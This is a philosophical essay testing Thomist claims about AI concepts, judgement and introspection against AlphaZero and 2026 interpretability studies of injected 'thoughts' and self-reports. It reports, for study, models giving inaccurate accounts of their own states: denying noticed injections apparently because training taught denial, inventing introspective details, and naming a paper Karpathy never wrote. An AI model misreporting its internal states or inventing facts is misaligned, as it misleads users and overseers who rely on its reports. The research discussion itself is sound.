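The mathematician Kit Yates suggests in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) that the proof may be mathematics' "Move 37". DeepMind's program AlphaGo played that move against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and experts at first took it for a mistake. AlphaGo had learned partly from human games. DeepMind's later program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, starting with only the rules, so its ideas about strategy can't have come from human players.

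Lisa Schut and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched AlphaZero for ideas that human chess players might lack. They looked for patterns in its internal numbers that separate the plans it chooses from weaker ones. They kept a pattern only if it fitted the numbers from AlphaZero's own games better than those from games between strong human players. The pattern also had to be teachable, meaning that an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from examples of it and then choose the better moves in new positions.

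They then gave four grandmasters chess puzzles based on these patterns. The players first tried some without help, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to others, and finally tried a new set. All four did better on the final set than on the first.

This comes closer to a new simple concept than anything in the mathematics. The grandmasters learned from examples, without a definition, as a child learns what a dog is, and could then deal with positions they had not seen. AlphaZero isn't a language model, but Klima's claim covers AI systems in general, and AlphaZero had no human texts from which to take the concept.

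Four players are too few to rule out that practice alone helped them. Human players may also have some of these ideas but rarely act on them, in which case a comparison with their games would make the ideas look newer than they are. Ordinary chess terms can also describe many of AlphaZero's plans, such as giving up a pawn for more space. A player who learns when to make such a sacrifice may have learned to weigh familiar concepts differently without gaining a new one.

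Klima could say that the grandmasters formed the concepts and the machine only supplied the examples. That might be true of the grandmasters, but it can't explain the whole experiment, because the researchers found each pattern inside AlphaZero before any grandmaster had seen the puzzles, and the weaker version of the program learned it without any human player.

### Whose idea it was

Thomists can accept all these results and reply that a model could be an instrument that helps to produce a new proof without having any concepts, as a saw helps to make a bench without having any idea of a bench.

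In his article on the sacraments, Aquinas adds the condition that an effect resembles its principal cause rather than its instrument. A couch, for example, resembles the plan in the craftsman's mind, not his axe. For the Riemann hypothesis, a Thomist can point to Alpöge, who had at least part of the plan. But no person had the idea for the 3-SAT algorithm before the model produced it, so it isn't clear whose mind the algorithm resembles.

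Perhaps the principal cause doesn't need to have the particular result in mind. Someone who types 3,487 × 9,216 into a calculator doesn't know the answer is 32,136,192. The calculator's makers didn't think of that number either, but they understood multiplication, which determines every product. The rules of logic likewise determine which steps in a proof are valid, but not which valid steps are worth taking, just as someone can know all the rules of chess and still play badly. Zador compares finding a proof to searching an enormous tree of possible arguments, a search that the people who wrote down the rules had not done.

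The credit could also go to mathematicians as a body. The Leiden Declaration, a statement on AI that thousands of mathematicians have signed since June 2026, says that AI does not replace "the collective human labor behind a result". The mathematician Tim Gowers agrees that an earlier proof by one of OpenAI's models drew on difficult human work, but he thinks no human should get credit for the solution itself. David Holmes, who helped write the declaration, told Quanta Magazine that authorship has traditionally combined several roles, such as having the idea, writing the text and taking responsibility for mistakes. A person can take responsibility for a model's proof without having had the idea, so responsibility doesn't show who or what the principal cause is.

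Farrell and his coauthors compare language models with markets, which explains how people could jointly produce something that none of them planned. The comparison doesn't help a Thomist much, because the price of wheat need not resemble anything in a farmer's mind. Aquinas also can't say that humanity as a whole had the idea, since he insisted that each person has their own intellect.

Aquinas's biology is a better comparison. He thought that a father's seed acts as his instrument even after it has left his body, and that it helps to form a child whose face the father never imagined. The father must have human nature, but he needs no plan of the child. Mathematicians might similarly be the principal cause of proofs that none of them planned, because training gave the model something of their way of reasoning. But a child grows up to think for itself, so the comparison suggests that the model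 could too, which is more than a Thomist wants to grant.

A Thomist could also say that nobody had the idea until a reader formed it. In the 1940s the Swiss engineer George de Mestral examined the burrs that stuck to his dog's coat, saw their tiny hooks, and got the idea for Velcro. The burrs had no concept of a fastener. Likewise, the model's output might have given computer scientists the concepts they now use to understand the algorithm, although the model had none.

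This is consistent, and it fits Aquinas's view that learners draw their own concepts from what they are given. But it means giving up the claim that the model only stores human meaning, because the model can't have borrowed an idea that no person had before. The new part of the output would be something like a natural sign, and a Thomist would need some other reason to deny that the model had a concept of it.

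### What would refute Klima's prediction

The prediction about analogy is the easier one to test. Suppose a model extends a concept to a new area without a hint from anyone and names the result. If textbooks still use the term twenty years later because mathematicians need it, the result would be a new concept by the standard we apply to Galois. The 3-SAT algorithm or the Riemann proof may already contain one, but it is too early to tell. McBurnett quotes Tao as saying that mathematicians should put more effort into digesting proofs, until a result has "its right proof rather than its first proof". Once they have done this for a proof that a model found without human guidance, they will be able to see which of its ideas can be dropped.

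Medicine would be a better place than mathematics to look for simple concepts. In 1936 the English physician Harold Himsworth reported that some people with diabetes respond strongly to insulin and others hardly respond at all. He had begun to separate two kinds of illness before anybody could say what distinguished them. Doctors later found that different diseases caused the difference, and that in one of them the immune system destroys the cells that make insulin.

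Researchers could give a network years of raw measurements from patients, with no diagnoses, doctors' notes or other labels. Suppose it picked out a group of patients that no doctor had noticed and marked them with a sign of its own. If doctors could not define the group in terms they already had, but learned from examples to recognise new members, the concept would be simple in the way "dog" is. The network would also have to exclude patients whose symptoms only looked similar, and predict which treatments would help those in the group. If doctors then discovered that these patients shared a cause that the measurements had not recorded, the network would have found a real kind of illness and not just a convenient way of sorting people.

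Klima could still say that the doctors formed the concept and that the network only sorted the patients. To make the test fair, he would have to say beforehand what else the network would need to do with the category. If he said that nothing it did would be enough, he would no longer be predicting what machines can do and would have to rely entirely on the argument that nothing material can carry a universal.

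## What possessing a meaning requires beyond borrowing it

A network that discovered a new kind of patient could not have borrowed the category from any doctor. But people can know things without discovering them. The doctor who explains insulin to her patient learned almost everything she knows about it from books and teachers, and that doesn't stop it from being knowledge. A Thomist who denies that a model knows has to say what the doctor has done with her borrowed knowledge that the model hasn't.

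### Whether people borrow their meaning too

John Searle used a French sentence about thirst to illustrate derived intentionality, which he contrasts with original intentionality. According to 1000-Word Philosophy (2014), meaning is original when it comes from the natural activities of a mind.

Dennett and Haugeland (1987), in *Intentionality*, illustrate derived meaning with an American drinks machine. A quarter puts the machine into a certain state, and it accepts the coin. Some worthless metal discs also put it into that state, and we call this a mistake only because the owners want quarters. If someone moves the machine to Panama, where some quarter-balboa coins have the same weight and size as quarters, it works as before, but its state now means that a quarter-balboa has arrived, and an American quarter counts as a fake. The state therefore seems to have no meaning of its own.

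Daniel Dennett thinks that human meaning is borrowed too. In a passage that Nanay (2006) quotes in *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines?*, he calls us "artefacts, in effect", which natural selection designed to help genes survive. He says that a shopping list in someone's head has no more meaning of its own than one on paper. If he is right, all meaning is borrowed, so we can't deny that a model knows things just because its meaning is borrowed.

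Nanay doubts that natural selection can do what Dennett needs. He draws on an argument by the philosopher Elliott Sober. Suppose a mutation gives an animal sharper eyes. Her brother, who lacks the mutation, starves, while she passes her sharper eyes on to her daughter. The daughter has sharp eyes because she inherited the mutation, and she would have had them even if her uncle had lived. So selection, which removed the uncle, doesn't seem to explain anything about her. Other philosophers reply that selection over many generations helps explain such traits, and Nanay accepts that it might at least explain why a trait is common in a population.

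Nanay also points out that an outside explanation is necessary for derived meaning but not sufficient. This is a more serious problem for Dennett, because it remains even if Sober is wrong. Natural selection may explain why hearts pump blood, but a heart still does its own pumping. Similarly, Dennett may have explained where our ability to mean things came from without showing that our thoughts now depend on anyone else for their meaning. By the same reasoning, explaining a model's dog feature by its training doesn't prove that the feature has only borrowed meaning.

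### A power received from someone else

Thomists have their own reason not to argue that a power isn't one's own because it came from elsewhere. In *Question Eleven*, Aquinas says that God implants the light of reason in us as a likeness of uncreated truth, and that we judge all things by it. He would therefore agree with Dennett that the human mind gets its power from outside, though not about the source. A Thomist who held that nobody can own a power they received would have to conclude that no human being knows anything.

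Aquinas thinks that a power we receive is still fully our own. He criticises Avicenna for holding that knowledge flows into us from a separate intelligence, while our own efforts only prepare us for it. He objects that this leaves nearer causes with no role. In his view, God gives things not only their existence but also "their existence as causes", so a fire really heats and a pupil really reasons. He adds that the pupil's knowledge resembles the teacher's but is distinct from it, so each has knowledge of their own.

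Klima similarly concedes that a child without the concepts that others hand down through language would have roughly the conceptual vocabulary of a feral child. But he insists that taking over these concepts "is not a mere copying process". Every speaker can go on to modify them, so on this view a borrowed concept can also be the speaker's own.

Klima's reason doesn't distinguish the child from a model clearly enough, since a model can also give a word a new use when asked. A Thomist needs to name something the child does with a concept that the model doesn't.

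### Judging, and knowing that one judges

Aquinas describes such an ability in the first question of *De Veritate*, where he asks whether there is truth in the senses. Fire heats a pot without being aware of heating it. A person who sees a stick in water is aware of seeing it, but sight can't compare the bent stick it presents with the real one. The intellect can make this comparison because it can turn back on its own act. It knows that it is thinking and how its thought relates to the thing, since it knows that the purpose of thinking is to conform to things. In question 16 of the *Summa*, he adds that the intellect does this when it judges. When someone judges that a thing really is as she conceives it, she knows a truth, whereas before she had only a likeness that happened to be accurate.

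Suppose a misprinted textbook says on page 40 that insulin raises blood glucose and on page 200 that insulin lowers it. The doctor notices that both can't be true and concludes that page 40 is wrong. She can also catch herself saying "raises" when she meant "lowers". But the two pages can stay in the same book for a century without either affecting the other. If the publisher inserts a correction slip, it is because a person found the mistake.

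Putting the book into a computer doesn't by itself make its meaning any less borrowed. Dennett and Haugeland imagine an automated encyclopedia that answers typed questions from its stored entries. If two entries disagreed, it would give one answer or the other depending on the question.

To pass Aquinas's test, a knower must treat what it holds as possibly false and recognise itself as the one holding it. This is a better test than origin because the source of the doctor's beliefs or the model's weights doesn't matter.

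### Pakaluk on contradiction

In his address of 11 June 2026 to the Pontifical Academy of St. Thomas Aquinas, Pakaluk argued that an AI cannot genuinely contradict itself. He meant that a contradiction doesn't affect a model as it affects someone who believes both halves of it, not that models never write inconsistent sentences.

Pakaluk's example is a Protestant who believes that Scripture alone is the rule of faith. A friend points out that Scripture doesn't state this rule and can't be used to settle which writings belong to it. The man could spend years investigating the problem, defer to Christians he admires, or avoid thinking about it. Pakaluk says that his response may change his character. A model that only becomes better at predicting what others would say goes through nothing like this.

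Several of Pakaluk's six considerations concern shame and the course of a life. A contradiction is ugly and dishonours a person before others, but an AI belongs to no community in which it could feel shame. Someone who contradicts himself in an important matter is also guilty of boasting, since he thought he knew something he didn't. A serious contradiction can run through a person's whole career, whereas an AI "exists in discrete sessions".

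These points may show that a model can't be wise, or can't be refuted the way Socrates refuted people, but they don't show that it can't judge. One of Pakaluk's own examples suggests that someone can judge without feeling shame. When Bertrand Russell told the logician Gottlob Frege that his system contained a contradiction, Frege replied that arithmetic was tottering. Pakaluk says Frege was discouraged rather than ashamed, yet Frege recognised the contradiction and judged that something in his system had to be false.

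Pakaluk's other points do concern judgement. The first is that nothing can be built on a contradiction. The second is that reason aims at truth, so anyone who embraces a contradiction embraces a falsehood. The third is that reasoning is possible partly because of the principle that a statement and its denial can't both be true, so a person who asserts a contradiction undermines his own reason. Pakaluk thinks an AI lacks all this, because a user can prompt it to affirm a contradiction and because its only goal is to predict the next token.

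The evidence from prompting is weak, because people also state contradictions without believing them. Pakaluk himself does this with his example, "Snow is white, and snow is not white." A more informative test would be how a model handles a contradiction that nobody asked it to produce. Pakaluk's description of the model's goal is also incomplete, since developers now train models to reach correct answers as well as to predict text. A Thomist could reply that the aim of answering correctly belongs to the developers, as the aim of keeping time belongs to the clockmaker.

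Pakaluk also says that an AI's account of itself can't be separated from what it detects, or should have detected, in itself. Researchers can test something close to this claim by changing a model's internal activity and asking the model about the change.

### What models report about their internal states

Anthropic first published the best-known test in 2025. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, asked Claude models to talk about a word such as "bread" and recorded their internal activity. He subtracted the average activity for other words, which left a pattern for bread. He then told a model that researchers can inject thoughts into its network, added the bread pattern to its activity, and asked whether it detected an injected thought. He used the same prompt in trials without an injection, so the model could not infer the answer from the prompt.

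Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before mentioning the word, and then identified the concept correctly. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials at the best settings. It reported no injected thoughts in 100 trials without an injection. The injected patterns also didn't increase how often it answered yes to unrelated questions.

The model sometimes failed in strange ways. When injected with the pattern for "ocean", it said it detected nothing and added that the ocean "remains calm and undisturbed". With "amphitheaters", it began to describe its mental state as normal, wrote the word in the middle of the sentence, and only then noticed that something was odd. When the injection was very strong, the concept dominated the response. A model injected with the pattern for "dust" reported a faint speck of dust.

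Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to what Aquinas means by knowing one's own act. He inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", as if the model had written it. When he asked about it, the model said the word was an accident. But if he also added the pattern for "bread" to the model's activity from just before that word, the model accepted the word as intentional. Its answer therefore depended on a record of its earlier activity and not just on the text, and a false record can mislead it about what it intended.

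Later studies made the original result look less impressive. Lederman and Mahowald (2026) found in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* that large open models could detect that something had happened even when they couldn't reliably identify what. Their wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete words such as "apple".

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, tested whether models detect injections or only notice that something is unusual. In some trials they left the model's activity alone and wrote in the prompt that it was obsessed with a certain concept. They then asked the model whether its prompt, its "thoughts" or neither had been manipulated. Llama 3.1 70B, which had done well when it only had to say whether there was an injection, was now close to chance and answered "thoughts" too often. Qwen 3 32B mostly answered that neither had been manipulated.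 Singh and colleagues add that a simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever some number passed a threshold. Such a rule might be very accurate, but it would be reacting to a signal more than making a judgment.

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, found parts of the network that produce these reports. They marked ten places in a text, injected a concept at one of them or at none, and asked the model which place had changed. Three models found the right place in 44 to 66 per cent of trials with an injection on average, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. One small group of components influenced whether the model reported a change, and one or two components in a later layer helped it choose the place. When the researchers gave the first group the activity from an injection at one place and the later components the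 activity from an injection at another, the model usually named the second place.

Zou and colleagues consider this introspection if the report depends on the internal change and doesn't merely translate it into an answer. Singh and colleagues also want evidence that the model represents its own states as states. Aquinas's test is closer to Singh and colleagues' test, because knowing how a thought relates to a thing takes more than detecting that the thought occurred.

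Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) show in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* that locating a change in a model's processing may require little. They altered a model's processing of one of nine sentences and asked it which one. They also trained a simple classifier to identify the altered sentence from the model's activity.

| Stage of training | Classifier | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|
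| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% (chance) |
| Finished base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

The classifier was right 37.2 per cent of the time before training, when all the weights were random. The information was therefore easy to find, and a model could learn to report it without any general ability to inspect itself. Pakaluk's claim also can't be right as a description of these systems, because the early model carried clear information about its own state but gave answers that were no better than guesses.

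*All Quiet on the Neural Front*, a 2026 study, describes a similar gap between a model's internal state and what it reports. An injected pattern for pain changed the model's behaviour and remained detectable where the answer was formed. Researchers could train the model to name the state without error, but when they questioned it without that training, it almost never reported pain more often than in the control conditions.

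A model's denial that it notices anything is weak evidence too. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, suspected that later training had taught models to deny having thoughts. Removing the internal pattern behind refusals from Gemma 3 27B raised its detection rate for injections from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent and its false alarm rate from zero to 7.3 per cent. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, raised a Qwen model's sensitivity from 0.3 to 39.9 per cent by giving it a document arguing that AI introspection is possible.

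### Reporting one's own preferences

Injected patterns are artificial, so another question is whether models can report what they learned in training. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, trained a model to make choices for 100 invented characters. One, Gregor Samsa, had to choose between washing machines. Each character gave hidden weights to five attributes, such as noise and price, and the training examples contained only the choices.

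The researchers later asked the model to state the weights. Early in training, its choices already followed the hidden weights closely (a correlation of 0.82), but the weights it stated matched those behind its choices poorly (0.25). After further training on choices alone, the correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83. In models that reported accurately, choosing and reporting also relied on more similar parts of the network. This is good evidence that the reports came from the same source as the choices.

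But the questions were about Samsa, so the model may have learned that Samsa dislikes noise and used this fact both to choose his washing machine and to describe his taste. That would be knowledge of a character, which a person could have without reflecting on any act of their own. The result also depended on model size. Qwen models with 4 and 8 billion weights learned to choose well but tended to report the opposite of what they did.

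*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls the evidence on whether models can access their own inner states "mixed". In one experiment it describes, a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. In another, models' judgements about whether sentences were grammatical matched their own probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

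### Knowing what one does not know

A doctor who isn't sure of a dose looks it up. Researchers test for something similar in models by measuring calibration. If a model assigns 80 per cent confidence to each of a hundred answers, about 80 should be right. Lindsey cites earlier work in which models showed some ability to estimate their own knowledge, but he adds that they sometimes claim knowledge they lack or deny knowledge they have.

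Good calibration would not prove that a language model makes judgements. A printed table of how often it rained on each date may give accurate odds for next year, even though the table makes no judgement about the weather.

It is more useful to know how a model comes to decline a question. The earlier Anthropic study of Claude 3.5 Haiku found that the model declined questions about people by default, and that features for familiar names suppressed this default. The researchers made up a person, Michael Batkin, and asked which sport he plays. The model declined to answer, but when they interfered with these features, it said he plays chess. It also named a paper that the well-known computer scientist Andrej Karpathy hadn't written, apparently because it recognised his name but had no good answer.

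People too rely on recognising a name, though it is a poor guide to whether they know the answer. Singh and colleagues note that psychologists have traced people's sense of what they will remember to familiarity and similar cues. But a person can also try to recall the paper, find that nothing comes to mind, and withdraw the answer. A Thomist should look for this second step in a model.

Singh and colleagues also re-examined an experiment on conflicting beliefs. Its designers gave models false evidence, for example that the capital of France is Rome, and measured how strongly the true and false answers registered inside the network. They then gave the models examples and asked them to predict each strength as one of three levels. Llama 3 70B was right about the true answer's strength 46 per cent of the time, but a simple classifier given only the words, such as "France" and "Rome", was right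 50 per cent of the time. The model may therefore have relied on the words rather than on any access to its own beliefs.

Models often correct themselves. While solving a long problem, a current model may write two lines that disagree, then go back and find the mistake. Outwardly, this is what the doctor does with pages 40 and 200. What happens inside the model is less clear, because training rewarded right answers, and attempts that include such checks are more likely to reach them. The model might be judging that a line is false, or it might have learned that going back at such points tends to lead to right answers. A student whose teacher rewards checking can also learn to check her work to earn marks, and may still see the mistake when she finds it.

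### What a Thomist could accept as judgement

Thomists may object that no behaviour could be enough. In the same article of *De Veritate*, Aquinas says that a sense can't turn back on itself completely, because it works through a bodily organ and no organ can come between a power and itself. A network would face the same difficulty. But Aquinas also says, in question 87 of the *Summa*, that understanding a stone and understanding that one understands it are two different acts. If the second act takes the first as its object, a later calculation could presumably take an earlier one as its object too. Something like this happened in Lindsey's experiment with "bread", where the model's answer depended on its earlier activity.

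A fair test would give a model two conflicting beliefs and check whether it detects the conflict without being prompted. Researchers could train it on manuals for a machine that doesn't exist. One manual would state that a valve closes under high pressure, and several others would describe events that could happen only if it opened. Later, they would ask the model to plan a repair that depends on the valve, without mentioning the conflict. They would also include odd but consistent manuals for other machines, so that the model couldn't pass by flagging everything unusual.

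A Thomist could accept as evidence of judgement that the model identified the conflict, worked out which claim had better support, and changed its answers to other questions that depended on the valve. The model should also keep its conclusion when a user merely insists the conclusion is wrong, and abandon it when the user offers a good reason. Researchers could then weaken the internal pattern for one of the claims and check whether the model's account of what it believes changes in the same way.

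Other behaviour would still look like imitation. A model might apologise fluently for a mistake and repeat it two sentences later, or abandon a correct answer whenever somebody objects. It might state its confidence in percentages that follow how people usually hedge. Vivid descriptions of an inner life wouldn't be evidence of more than imitation either. When Claude said that an injected thought about constellations felt "artificially placed", it was right about the injection, but Lindsey warns that such details may be invented.

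If the weights stay fixed, a model that corrected its belief about the valve would make the same mistake in the next conversation. This supports Pakaluk's remark about discrete sessions, and it means the model lacks the ability to keep what it has learned, which Aquinas attributes to the possible intellect. But a man with severe amnesia who finds an error in his accounts in the morning has still judged that they were wrong, even if he has forgotten it by the afternoon.
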